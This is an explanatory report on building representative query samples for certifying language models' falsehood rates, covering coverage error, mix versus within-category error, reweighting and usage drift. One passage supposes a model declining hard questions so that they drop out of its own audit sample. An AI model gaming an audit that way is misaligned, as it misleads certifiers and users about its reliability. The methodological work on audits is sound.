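# Building Representative Query Samples for Auditing the Truthfulness of Language Models

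## What a truthfulness audit samples

A truthfulness audit samples a language model's answers to measure how often they contain false statements. Its result is a falsehood rate, the share of sampled answers that a judge finds false. This rate is defined only for a particular distribution of queries, meaning which questions are asked and how often. For example, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that gpt-5-thinking made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the same model gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions.

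The questions explain only part of that gap. The model could search the web when answering the ChatGPT prompts but not the SimpleQA questions, and one rate counts long responses with a major error while the other counts wrong one-line answers. Still, a reader who hears that a model "is wrong 5% of the time" needs to know what it was asked. This matters most when an outside body (the certifier) vouches for the rate so that users don't have to take the word of the company that builds and runs the model (the developer).

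The dependence on queries fits in one line. Let f(q) be the probability that the model's answer to a query q contains a falsehood, and p(q) the share of all queries that q makes up. The falsehood rate is then

R = Σ p(q) f(q),

with the sum running over every query. The model, with its settings and tools, determines f. The people who use it determine p. An auditor who takes questions from elsewhere puts another p into the sum and will usually get another R, even if every single judgement of true and false is right.

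### The steps of an audit

The auditor defines the population of uses that the truthfulness rate should describe, finds a source of queries for it, draws a sample, collects the model's answers, judges them, and computes the rate. The first three steps determine whether the queries are representative, but errors in the later steps can also make the rate inaccurate.

The population an audit samples from might be every conversation with a chatbot over a month, or only the questions about tax. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports separately on five subject areas, including law, finance and current events.

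Whether a sample of real conversations is representative also depends on how the conversations are selected. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. This selects for questions that earlier models got wrong, and OpenAI warned in the Astra card that the error rates should be much higher than the true rates in production. Such a sample can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but not, on its own, how often users encounter mistakes.

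The auditor then collects answers, ideally with the same access to web search, hidden instructions from the developer, and amount of reasoning that users get. To cover long conversations as well as single questions, the auditor can take a conversation prefix (a logged conversation cut off after one of the user's messages) and have the audited model write a new reply to it, which is known as resampling. Even when the queries come from real use, the conditions may not match it. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 30% fewer responses with errors than its predecessor on queries from ChatGPT, but the company had set reasoning effort to the maximum and switched on a search tool, which presumably not every user does.

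To judge GPT-5's responses, OpenAI used another language model with web access, which extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for errors. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with this grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Disagreement on 25% of claims is a lot when the error rate being measured is a few per cent, and better queries don't reduce it.

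Last, the auditor has to choose what to count and what to divide by, such as false claims out of all claims or responses containing a falsehood out of all responses. If 2% of claims are false, independently of one another, and each response makes ten claims, then about 18% of responses contain a falsehood. The two rates can also change by different amounts. OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

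Auditors also need a rule for counting "I don't know" answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA. o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and gave no specific answer to the remaining 52%. The second model's falsehood rate is 26% if the auditor divides by all questions and 54% if the auditor divides by attempted answers, so readers of a certificate need to know which denominator was used.

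### Population, frame and coverage

Survey researchers have standard terms for the first three steps, which a small poll can illustrate. Suppose a town council wants to know what share of the town's 10,000 adults, the target population, would like the library to open on Sundays. The pollster phones people from the landline directory, which lists 6,000 of those adults. The directory is the sampling frame, the list from which the pollster draws the sample. Of the adults in the directory, 40% want Sunday opening. Of the other 4,000, who are mostly younger and busy during the week, 70% do. The poll will therefore come out near 40%, although the true figure for the town is 52%.

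The difference is coverage error, the bias that arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. Phoning more people would not remove it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of opinion among people listed in the directory. The gap in the list biased the poll only because the missing adults held different views from the rest.

In an audit, the population consists of uses of the model rather than adults. The target population is the set of real uses that the certificate should describe, and the sampling frame is the list or source from which the auditor draws queries. Production traffic is the queries and conversations that real users send to the deployed product. In the simplest case, the certificate should cover everything people do with the product, so the target population is all production traffic.

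A developer may be able to sample only some of its users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often the new model would produce content that the company's policies forbid. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models, excluded conversations that mix text with images or other media, and sampled uniformly from the rest. The sampling method seems sound, but the frame excluded users who had withheld permission. If those users ask about different things, a uniform sample of everyone else's conversations will not reveal it. A truthfulness audit that drew on the same conversations would have the same limitation.

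### Five sources of queries

Production logs are the developer's stored records of production traffic. An auditor with access to them can draw past conversations at random and put them to the model again.

Usage summaries come from the same records, but software first groups the conversations by topic or task, so people see only each group's description and size. A certifier could use the sizes to decide how many questions about cooking, contracts or computer code to include in the sample.

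Public chat corpora are collections of real conversations that researchers have published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes one such corpus, WildChat, as holding one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, by people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to the release of their transcripts with identifying details removed.

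Synthetic queries are user messages written by a language model instead of a person. LongFact, one of the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5, consists of synthetic questions that require detailed answers about specific things, such as people or places, or about broad concepts.

Curated question sets are fixed pools of test questions that people chose or wrote. Examples include SimpleQA and the FActScore set of prompts for biographies of notable people.

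### The proposal to certify truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed two kinds of institution for judging the truthfulness of AI systems. Certification bodies would assess whether a whole system is robustly truthful, mainly before its release. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements when someone challenged them. Both would judge truth rather than honesty, because a judge can check a statement against the world without first settling what, if anything, the system believes. Since no system is always right, the proposal targeted "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

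For a system as a whole, Evans and colleagues suggested measuring the average number of negligent falsehoods "on some distribution of inputs", per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. They noted that a rate per claim would reward a system for padding its answers with obvious truths. They also saw two large difficulties with the measure, the first being the number of answers to check. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, the test needs at least thousands of inputs. A random sample of 1,000 queries would have a 37% chance of containing no such falsehood, and a sample of 3,000 would still have a 5% chance. Evans and colleagues expected at least part of the work to be automated, because people cannot practically check that many answers by hand.

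The second difficulty Evans and colleagues raised was that test inputs have to match those the system receives after release. A developer could hire people to talk to the system, but the testers would have to behave exactly as normal users do. Evans and colleagues thought this feasible for highly structured tasks such as customer service but doubtful for general conversation. Automated testers would be cheaper but might behave differently from people, in which case a system could be truthful throughout its certification and then lie to real users.

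The paper offers two partial remedies, both based on real use. Evaluators could search the first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, if the users consent, and for a minor update to a model they could reuse conversations with the previous version. The paper leaves open which distribution a certificate should describe and who would supply the queries. The "information" category in its table of certification requirements includes comprehensive access to the system before deployment, but not access to what users ask. This omission was natural in 2021, when so few people talked to such systems that there was little production traffic to sample.

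Evans and colleagues also pointed out that some average-case tests need no special access to a system, so independent institutions could run them on any publicly available one. Public access is enough to put questions to the model, but an institution also has to know what other people ask in order to choose the right questions in the right proportions.

### Who holds the real queries

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, write that a developer can sample its own production data to check how often different failures occur. Because user conversations are private, the developer usually cannot share them with academics, independent researchers or safety organisations, so the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. The privacy concern is real, since people discuss medical, legal and family matters with chatbots. But the company with the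 best sampling frame is also the one being audited, and it has an obvious interest in a low falsehood rate.

Evans and colleagues worried that a developer might show certifiers one system and release another. Similarly, a developer that supplies the query sample could leave out, deliberately or through an innocent choice of filter, the kinds of question its model answers badly. A certifier who has never seen the traffic would have trouble noticing. Certifiers who gather their questions elsewhere avoid this problem, but they then need to learn whether those questions resemble real use, and the direct way is to compare them with real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll could test predictions from WildChat against production data because their employer, OpenAI, holds the data. A certifier outside OpenAI would have to rely on their report of the result.

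## Defining whose use the certificate describes

Before certifiers can compare a set of questions with real use, they have to say which use they mean. "Everything people do with the product" is too vague a definition, because the target population depends on whether a twenty-message conversation counts once or twenty times, whether a company's automated requests count, and which month's users the rate describes.

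### What counts as one use

The simplest method is to give every message equal weight. The certificate then covers all the replies the model wrote, and long conversations weigh heavily in it. The certifier could instead draw conversations at random and take one reply from each. A quick question about a film's release date then weighs as much as an afternoon spent on a tax return, and errors in long sessions count for little.

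OpenAI notes that some of the shares it reports for ChatGPT use changed when it switched from sampling conversations to sampling messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used one message from each of a uniform sample of conversations. OpenAI's regular statistics, called Signals, come from a uniform sample of messages, as its *Download data and methodology* explains. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified one random prompt per conversation with M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, so its shares are easier to compare with the 2025 ChatGPT figures than with Signals.

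The message is a poor unit for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, notes that one use of an agent can be a whole delegated workflow. In Anthropic's June report on how people use its model Claude (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Counting by message would give the chat version thirteen times the weight, although the requests are similar. Counting by model call might give the agent more weight, because Claude Code splits coding work into many small calls (Anthropic, *Learning curves*, March 2026). For agents, the finished piece of work that the user receives seems the better unit.

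A falsehood does harm mostly when somebody reads it, which is a reason to count only answers that people read. But a log records that the model sent a reply, not whether anyone read it, and people may never see an agent's intermediate text. The certifier can exclude intermediate text but should note the exclusion in the certificate.

### Light and heavy users

Suppose a product has 100 users in a month. Ninety light users ask one query each, and 8% of the answers they get contain a falsehood. Ten heavy users ask 90 queries each, and 3% of their answers contain a falsehood. Of the 990 answers, about 34 contain a falsehood (7 for the light users and 27 for the heavy ones), so the rate per query is about 3.5%. The average rate across users is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 3% = 7.5%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the heavy users are 10% of the users but send 91% of the queries.

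In general, let user u send n(u) queries and get falsehoods at the rate r(u). The per-query rate weights each r(u) by n(u), while the per-user rate weights every user equally, and

per-query rate − per-user rate = Cov(n, r) / mean(n).

The covariance is negative when people who ask more get fewer falsehoods per answer, as in the example. If how much people ask is unrelated to how often they get falsehoods, the two rates are equal and the certifier doesn't have to choose between them.

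The per-query rate describes the model's total output, so it suits anyone concerned with how many false statements a chatbot gives its users. Heavy users receive most of those statements. The rate is also easy to estimate, since the certifier can sample queries without knowing who sent them.

The per-user rate is more useful to a person deciding whether to trust the product, because that person is far more likely to be one of the ninety than one of the ten. A certificate of 3.5% would understate that person's error rate by more than half. To estimate the per-user rate, the certifier draws users at random and takes one query from each, so it doesn't matter that most of them sent only one. The certifier needs a way to tell users apart, and a person with two accounts counts twice.

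Neither rate measures the chance that a user gets at least one falsehood. If errors are independent, that chance is 94% over the month for a heavy user in the example, and about 17% of all users get at least one.

A good certificate would give the per-query rate and separate rates for light and heavy users, since readers know roughly which group they belong to. If there is room for only one number, the per-query rate is the safer choice because nobody has to track individual users to check it. The wording should then be "3.5% of answers", without implying that the typical user sees 3.5%.

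The 8% and 3% are invented, but light and heavy users do ask for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's consumer chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations for people active on at most ten days and 8.9% for people active on 26 days or more. Travel made up 3.2% for the light users and 1.2% for the heavy users. From early on, the heavy users also wrote more complex messages and held longer conversations.

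Hicke and Tomlinson didn't check whether the answers were true, so their study can't show which group gets more falsehoods. Heavy users might well get more, because their requests are harder. *Learning curves* provides a hint of the opposite. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and the gap was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task. However, Claude judged success, which is not the same as truth, and people who kept getting bad answers may have left before six months.

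### Products, languages and dates

A certificate for a consumer app doesn't apply to the same model used at work. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, against 27% for ChatGPT. Use also varies within companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that early-career workers send many more messages than their senior colleagues through ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations. A per-query rate for that product would therefore give more weight to junior staff's questions.

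A rate that pools several products can also change when no single product's rate has. The text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. If consumer use grew more slowly, a pooled rate would have moved towards the enterprise rate. It is better to certify each product separately, including voice, where people may phrase questions differently and can't glance at a source while listening.

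OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. An audit with only English questions can support a certificate only for English use, which on these figures leaves out the main language of most users. Users in different countries also ask for different things. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, analyse or find images and other media are 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

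The definition also needs a time window. Anthropic's earlier usage reports each drew on seven days of conversations. Its June report sampled continuously and found swings that a one-week sample can miss. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical and investment questions. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Recipe requests at 6 p.m. were 2.3 times their average.

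The sampling window should contain whole weeks and all hours of the day. A sample from a single month describes only that month's use. A certifier who wants to make a claim about tax questions has to include the filing season or sample tax questions separately, and one who wants to make a general claim about a year has to sample queries from throughout the year.

### Messages with nothing to get wrong

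Some messages give a model little opportunity to say anything false. If 5% of answers to factual requests contain a falsehood, and 40% of all messages are greetings, requests for poems and the like, the rate over all messages is 3%. Both rates are legitimate, but a product will look more truthful on the rate over all messages if its users chat more, and a reader with a factual question needs the 5% rate.

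A sample limited to messages that ask for information would miss the facts people find in the things a model makes for them. OpenAI's Signals, for example, separates "asking" from "doing" and "expressing", and keeping only the first category would have this effect. In Anthropic's June report, explanations were the main output of 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, and documents and reports were the main output of 15%. An invented figure is equally false in either. Editing can also introduce errors, and Counts and colleagues found that almost a quarter of M365 Copilot Chat use is for editing text.

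The certifier should decide which messages count before seeing any answers, and should apply the rule to users' messages so that every model gets the same questions. If the rule kept only answers that contain factual claims, a model that declined to answer the hardest questions would remove them from its own sample. Some replies will contain nothing to check, and the auditor can count those separately.

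Automated traffic needs its own rule, since one script can outweigh thousands of people in a per-query rate. Hicke and Tomlinson removed likely bots from their Bing Copilot data, and in the public corpus WildChat they found bursts of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation. Excluding this traffic suits a certificate about people who chat, but a business that mainly uses the model for such jobs would want a rate for them alone.

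### Who is missing from published usage studies

A certifier without access to production traffic might take the target mix from a published usage study, but these studies leave out many users for reasons of privacy, law or research design. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers only plans that individuals manage for themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a small independent study, covers 300 people who agreed to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them.

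| Study | Use covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Signals | Individual ChatGPT plans, July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise and Codex; under the methodology as of early 2026, also declared under-18s, people who opted out of model training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts |
| OpenAI, June 2026, on how use deepens | A 0.1% sample of individual accounts opened from October 2025 | Under-18s, banned users, people who sent nothing for 28 days after joining |
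| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Enterprise, January 2024 to March 2026 | Personal accounts, other plans, the API |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API traffic | API traffic that doesn't go directly through Anthropic; in the linked survey, people with fewer than five sessions |
| Counts and colleagues | M365 Copilot Chat, mainly February 2026 | Data that must stay within the EU, educational institutions, Copilot functions built into documents and email |
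| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot, April to September 2024 | Non-English interfaces, likely bots, anyone active from January to March 2024 |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 donated ChatGPT histories | Anyone with under 100 conversations or under 90 days of activity |

Combining the studies still leaves gaps. For instance, OpenAI's individual and enterprise data leave out the API. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also states that consumer figures understate workplace and educational use.

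The people left out also differ in what they ask. Teenagers presumably ask about homework more than adults do, and people who withhold their data from training may do so because they discuss sensitive matters. Karnam and colleagues needed long histories to study change over time, but their threshold removes every light user in the example above. A certifier who weights an audit by Signals is in effect certifying the model for adults on individual plans who allow training on their conversations, and the certificate should identify that group.

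### How the mix drifts

Even a well-defined population changes. Between the first and last ten days of the six months that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot tasks, and requests to find a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

If the model states a falsehood in 6% of lookups and 2% of everything else, this fall in lookups lowers the overall rate from 4.5% to 4.0% even though the model hasn't changed. The number of messages per conversation also grew by about half, which matters if the certificate counts conversations with at least one falsehood. If 3% of replies contain a falsehood and errors are independent, the chance that a conversation contains at least one is 11% with four replies and 17% with six.

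Hicke and Tomlinson traced the drift mostly to new users. Individuals barely changed what they used Copilot for, but people who joined later used it differently from those who joined earlier. A certifier who followed a fixed panel of users would have missed most of the drift. The size of the drift in Copilot's whole traffic is less certain, because the sample excluded everyone active in the first three months of 2024. If those established users kept their habits, the whole traffic changed less than the sample did.

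People may change more over longer periods. In the histories Karnam and colleagues collected, which run from December 2022 to January 2026, heavy users consulted ChatGPT on a widening range of topics, with a marked rise in health questions. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task kinds is cumulative, so it can rise even if people's habits are fairly fixed. The growth in messages is enough to shift a per-query rate towards long-standing users.

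Use of other products has also shifted. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. The casual users may stay after the holidays, so a certifier needs at least a year of figures to separate seasonal changes from trends. In M365 Copilot, the share of prompts seeking information fell by 5% during the summer of 2025, though Counts and colleagues caution that this may only mean other uses grew faster.

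### Hard cases

A model that hasn't been released has no users, so the closest available population is the users of its predecessor. The certificate can give the rate at which the new model answers falsely on, for example, the questions people asked the old model in September. This is a forecast, and the certificate should label it as one until someone repeats the measurement on the new model's own traffic. OpenAI has checked forecasts of this general kind against later production data.

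With an API model, the developer may see the requests but not the products that send them, so it can't tell whether a reply went straight to a customer, whether the client's software corrected it, or whether anyone read it. Anthropic reports that in its API traffic the share of automated sales work, including researching prospects and drafting cold emails, at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. The person who reads a falsehood in such an email never chose to use Claude and isn't counted among its users. A developer's certificate can cover the replies its model returns to API requests, but not the products built on them, whose makers would need their own certificates. As with heavy users, a single large client could dominate the rate, so a breakdown by type of client would help.

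The most awkward case is a product whose use changes because the model got better. After the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose. Something similar can happen with factual questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the old model gets 2% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 4.0%. A new model cuts these rates to 1% and 8%. People notice and start asking more hard questions, until half of their questions are hard. The overall error rate is now 4.5%, although the new model is better at both kinds of question.

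On the old mix of questions, the new model would score 2.4%. The certifier should report both this figure, which shows whether the model improved, and the 4.5% that its users now encounter. Reporting only the current rate would penalize the developer for having earned people's trust, while reporting only the rate on the old mix would hide the fact that users see more errors than before.

### How long a certificate lasts

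If a model's falsehood rate was 4% in September 2026, that remains true of September, but it becomes a less reliable guide to the current rate as use changes. The certifier can estimate how quickly this happens. As long as the model's rate on each kind of task stays the same, changes in use can alter the overall rate by at most the share of use that has moved from one kind of task to another, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

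In the Bing Copilot data, the combined share of lookups and website searches fell by 16.8 percentage points in about six months. If use keeps shifting at that pace and the falsehood rates for different kinds of task lie within 4 points of one another, a certificate meant to be right to within half a point would stay within that margin until 12.5% of use had shifted, which would take about four and a half months. If the rates lie up to 20 points apart, the limit would be 2.5% of use, reached in less than a month. These are worst cases, because shifts between kinds of task partly cancel out, but they ignore changes within a kind, such as lookups turning from film trivia to medicine.

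Three months seems a reasonable default for a consumer chatbot, with an earlier end if the developer changes the model or its search tools, or adds a feature that brings in new uses. Certifiers can use published figures to watch for larger shifts. OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates when it presented Signals in February, and the 26 October release covers data through the end of September. Because Signals groups use into broad topics, certifiers could detect a surge in requests for images, but not a move to harder questions about the same subjects.

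## How unrepresentative queries bias the measured falsehood rate

An audit can misjudge real use because its mix of topics is wrong or because its questions within a topic are too hard or too easy. The second error can occur even when the mix is right, since people's questions can get harder while their topics stay the same. It helps to separate the two errors because an auditor who knows the real mix can usually correct the first, but the second is more difficult to deal with.

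### Mix error and within-category error

Sort all queries into categories. Let p(k) be category k's share of real use and q(k) its share of the test (q no longer stands for a single query). Let r_test(k) be the model's falsehood rate on the test's questions in the category, and r_real(k) its rate on the questions that users ask. The audit measures Σ q(k) r_test(k), while the true rate is Σ p(k) r_real(k). Adding and subtracting Σ p(k) r_test(k) splits the difference in two:

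measured − true = Σ [q(k) − p(k)] r_test(k) + Σ p(k) [r_test(k) − r_real(k)].

The first sum is the mix error, which comes from having categories in the wrong proportions. The second is the within-category error, which comes from test questions that are harder or easier than real ones in the same category.

Suppose an auditor fills most of the test with hard questions about the details of particular people, places and works, because hard questions separate good models from bad ones.

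| Category | Share of real use | Share of test | Falsehood rate | Contribution to mix error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday explanations | 60% | 10% | 2% | −1.0 points |
| Practical advice | 30% | 20% | 5% | −0.5 points |
| Details of particular things | 10% | 70% | 30% | +18.0 points |

If the test questions in each category are representative of real ones, the true falsehood rate is 5.7%. The audit measures 22.2%, nearly four times as high, and the 16.5-point excess is all mix error, which arises because the categories appear in different proportions in the audit than in real use. Adversarial filtering, which keeps only questions that some model answered wrongly, also inflates the rate.

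Now suppose the test's questions about details are about minor figures, while users mostly ask about famous ones, so the model gets only 15% of users' questions in this category wrong. The true rate is then 4.2%. The audit still measures 22.2%, which is 18 points too high. Mix error accounts for 16.5 of those points and within-category error for the other 1.5.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same split to explain why an algorithm's average error changes between two settings. However, the sizes of the two parts depend on the order of the steps. If the auditor weights the difference in mix by the real falsehood rates instead of the test rates, the mix error is 7.5 points and the within-category error is 10.5. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing the two sets of error rates on a third, shared distribution of inputs.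 For an audit, the order in the formula is more useful because its second sum is the error that remains after the auditor corrects the mix.

The split between mix error and within-category error also depends on how the auditor defines the categories. If the auditor divides the details category into minor and famous subjects, the within-category error in the example becomes a mix error, because the test has too many questions about minor subjects.

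The two errors can cancel. With the original rates, the true rate is 5.7%. A test with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would also measure 5.7% if its questions about details were so easy that the model got only 16% of them wrong. The mix error of +1.4 points would offset the within-category error of −1.4 points. This match is a coincidence and may not hold for a different model.

The wrong mix of queries can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model has falsehood rates of 4%, 6% and 20% in the three categories. Its overall rate in real use would be 6.2%, slightly worse than the first model's 5.7%, but on the auditor's test it would look much better, at 15.6% against 22.2%.

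### When the frame leaves out part of real use

Coverage error is an extreme case of mix error, in which some real use has no share of the test at all. Let c be the share of the target population that the sampling frame covers, R_covered the falsehood rate in that part and R_uncovered the rate in the rest. The true rate is c R_covered + (1 − c) R_uncovered, but an audit that samples the frame perfectly measures R_covered. So

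bias = (1 − c)(R_covered − R_uncovered).

If the sampling frame covers 80% of use, and the falsehood rate is 3% inside the frame and 8% outside it, the bias is 0.2 × (3% − 8%) = −1 percentage point. The rate on the certificate would be 3%, when the true rate is 4%.

*Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) applied this formula to a US telephone survey on health, to estimate the bias if the survey moved to the web and lost the 15% of adults who didn't use the internet. Of those adults, 38.2% reported fair or poor health, against 14.8% of internet users, so a web survey would understate poor health by 3.5 points. It would understate smoking by only 0.7 points and overstate binge drinking by 1.4 points. The same people are missing in all three cases, so the share of people missing from a frame doesn't determine the size or direction of the bias.

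A developer can usually count the conversations it excluded, which gives the certifier c. The falsehood rate in those conversations is harder to learn, but the certifier can still bound the overall rate. With 80% coverage and a measured rate of 3%, the true rate is at least 2.4%, even if the excluded conversations contain no falsehoods. If the certifier is confident that at most 20% of the excluded conversations contain falsehoods, the true rate is at most 6.4%. This range is wide, but reporting 3% alone assumes that the excluded conversations have the same falsehood rate as the rest.

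### How large the mix error can be

Suppose the model has the same chance f(x) of stating a falsehood on each individual query x in the test as in real use. This requires the same settings, search tools and preceding conversation. The gap between the measured and true rates then can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of queries:

|Σ q(x) f(x) − Σ p(x) f(x)| ≤ ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|.

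Total variation distance is the share of the test that the auditor would have to replace to match real use. The gap between the measured falsehood rate and the rate in real use is largest if the model always errs on queries that the test over-represents and never errs on the others. If f(x) stays within a narrower range, the gap is at most the distance times the width of that range, as in the earlier limit on how far changes in use can move a certified rate.

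In the three-category example, the distance is ½ (50 + 10 + 60) = 60 points. The falsehood rates range from 2% to 30%, so the mix error can be at most 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 points, close to the actual error of 16.5.

The same bound is of little use for individual queries. Few test questions appear word for word in real traffic, so the distance between the two sets is near 100%, and the bound allows almost any gap between the measured falsehood rate and the rate in real traffic. The distance is easy to calculate for categories, but the bound then limits only the mix error.

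### Correcting the mix by reweighting

If the certifier knows the real shares, for example from a usage summary, they can easily remove the mix error by giving each answer the weight p(k)/q(k), which is 6 for everyday explanations, 1.5 for practical advice and 1/7 for details of particular things. The weighted test has the real mix of 60%, 30% and 10%, and its falsehood rate is 5.7% instead of 22.2%. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive an estimator with similar weights in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. It turns benchmark scores into a score for a particular deployment, but their experiments tested only their estimates for separate categories.

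Reweighting gives the correct falsehood rate if two conditions hold. The test must include every kind of query in real use, and within each kind the model must err as often on test questions as on real ones. The second condition fails when the real falsehood rate for details is 15%. Reweighting still gives 5.7%, although the true rate is 4.2%. That removes 16.5 of the 18 percentage points of error but leaves the estimate more than a third too high.

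The certifier can check the first condition by looking for empty categories, since no weight can make up for questions that nobody asked the model. But a broad category can still have few or no questions on some of the uses it covers. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for test questions on a given use. When they changed a search from Python programming to Go programming, the number of available questions dropped sharply. A certifier who weighted "programming" by its real share of use would mostly be giving Go users the falsehood rate for Python.

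A category with few questions causes a milder problem, which is a wider margin of error. If the test in the example has 1,000 questions, only 100 are everyday explanations, but those 100 make up 60% of the reweighted result. The margin of error is then about 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 queries drawn from real use. Finer categories make it more plausible that test and real questions are alike within each category, but they also leave more categories empty or nearly empty.

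### Why the second condition often fails

Questions on the same subject can differ in wording, in difficulty, and in whether they appeared in the model's training data. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on rephrased versions of the problems in three benchmarks. On average, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one phrasing was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every phrasing. For instance, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the original wording, but it solved every phrasing of fewer than 40% of the problems.

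These figures exaggerate the risk to an audit, which needs the average over users' phrasings, not the best or worst case. With enough phrasings, even occasional random errors would produce a wide gap between those extremes. A more relevant finding for an audit is that wherever a model's accuracy started above 60%, rephrasing turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is partly because a model that starts at 93% has little room to improve, but it still suggests that a test with a single tidy wording will tend to overstate a strong model's accuracy.

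Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested whether a more elaborate adjustment could solve the problem by combining reweighting with a second model that predicted errors from the text. They used GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition maths problems to predict its results on altered versions. The predictions were still too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed the logic of the problem rather than superficial details such as the numbers.

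Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones. A model audited for truthfulness with published questions may likewise have learned the answers. Its measured falsehood rate would then be too low in every category, and reweighting the categories would not reveal the error.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difference that an adjustment can miss: those outside the text, such as who wrote it, and those in the text but not in the numerical summary that the adjustment uses. They calculate how wrong the estimate could be if the missed differences had a given strength. A certifier can do a simple version of this by hand. If the real falsehood rate in every category might be up to a third higher or lower than the test's, the reweighted 5.7% becomes a range from 3.8% to 7.6%. The certifier chooses the one-third margin by judgement,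 but readers can see it and disagree with it.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Asking more questions does not reduce the bias, just as phoning more people would not have reduced it in the library poll. With 1,000 questions, the unweighted test in the example gives a falsehood rate of 22.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With 100,000 questions, the margin falls to 0.26 points, but the estimate stays at 22.2%.

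*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys, one of them run through Facebook, persistently gave higher vaccination rates than the official figures. The Facebook survey's margins of error were so small that they had essentially no chance of containing the true rate. The paper sums up the problem as "the larger the data size, the surer we fool ourselves". *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same problem in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, against 14% for a more carefully designed survey of about 2,700.

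*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy, but argues that no single number can sum up a survey's suitability for every purpose. This is a fair point that also applies to audits. A biased test can still show that a new version of a model has improved in a certain category. But a certificate is a claim about the level of the falsehood rate, so the bias matters a great deal when issuing one.

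Reweighting left the estimate 1.5 percentage points too high when the true rate was 4.2%. A random sample of only about 180 real queries would have a typical error of the same size. A larger random sample would be more accurate on average than the reweighted test, even if that test had a million questions.

Many test questions are also near-copies of one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with families of ten similar prompts, where results within each family have a correlation of 0.1. A thousand such prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones.

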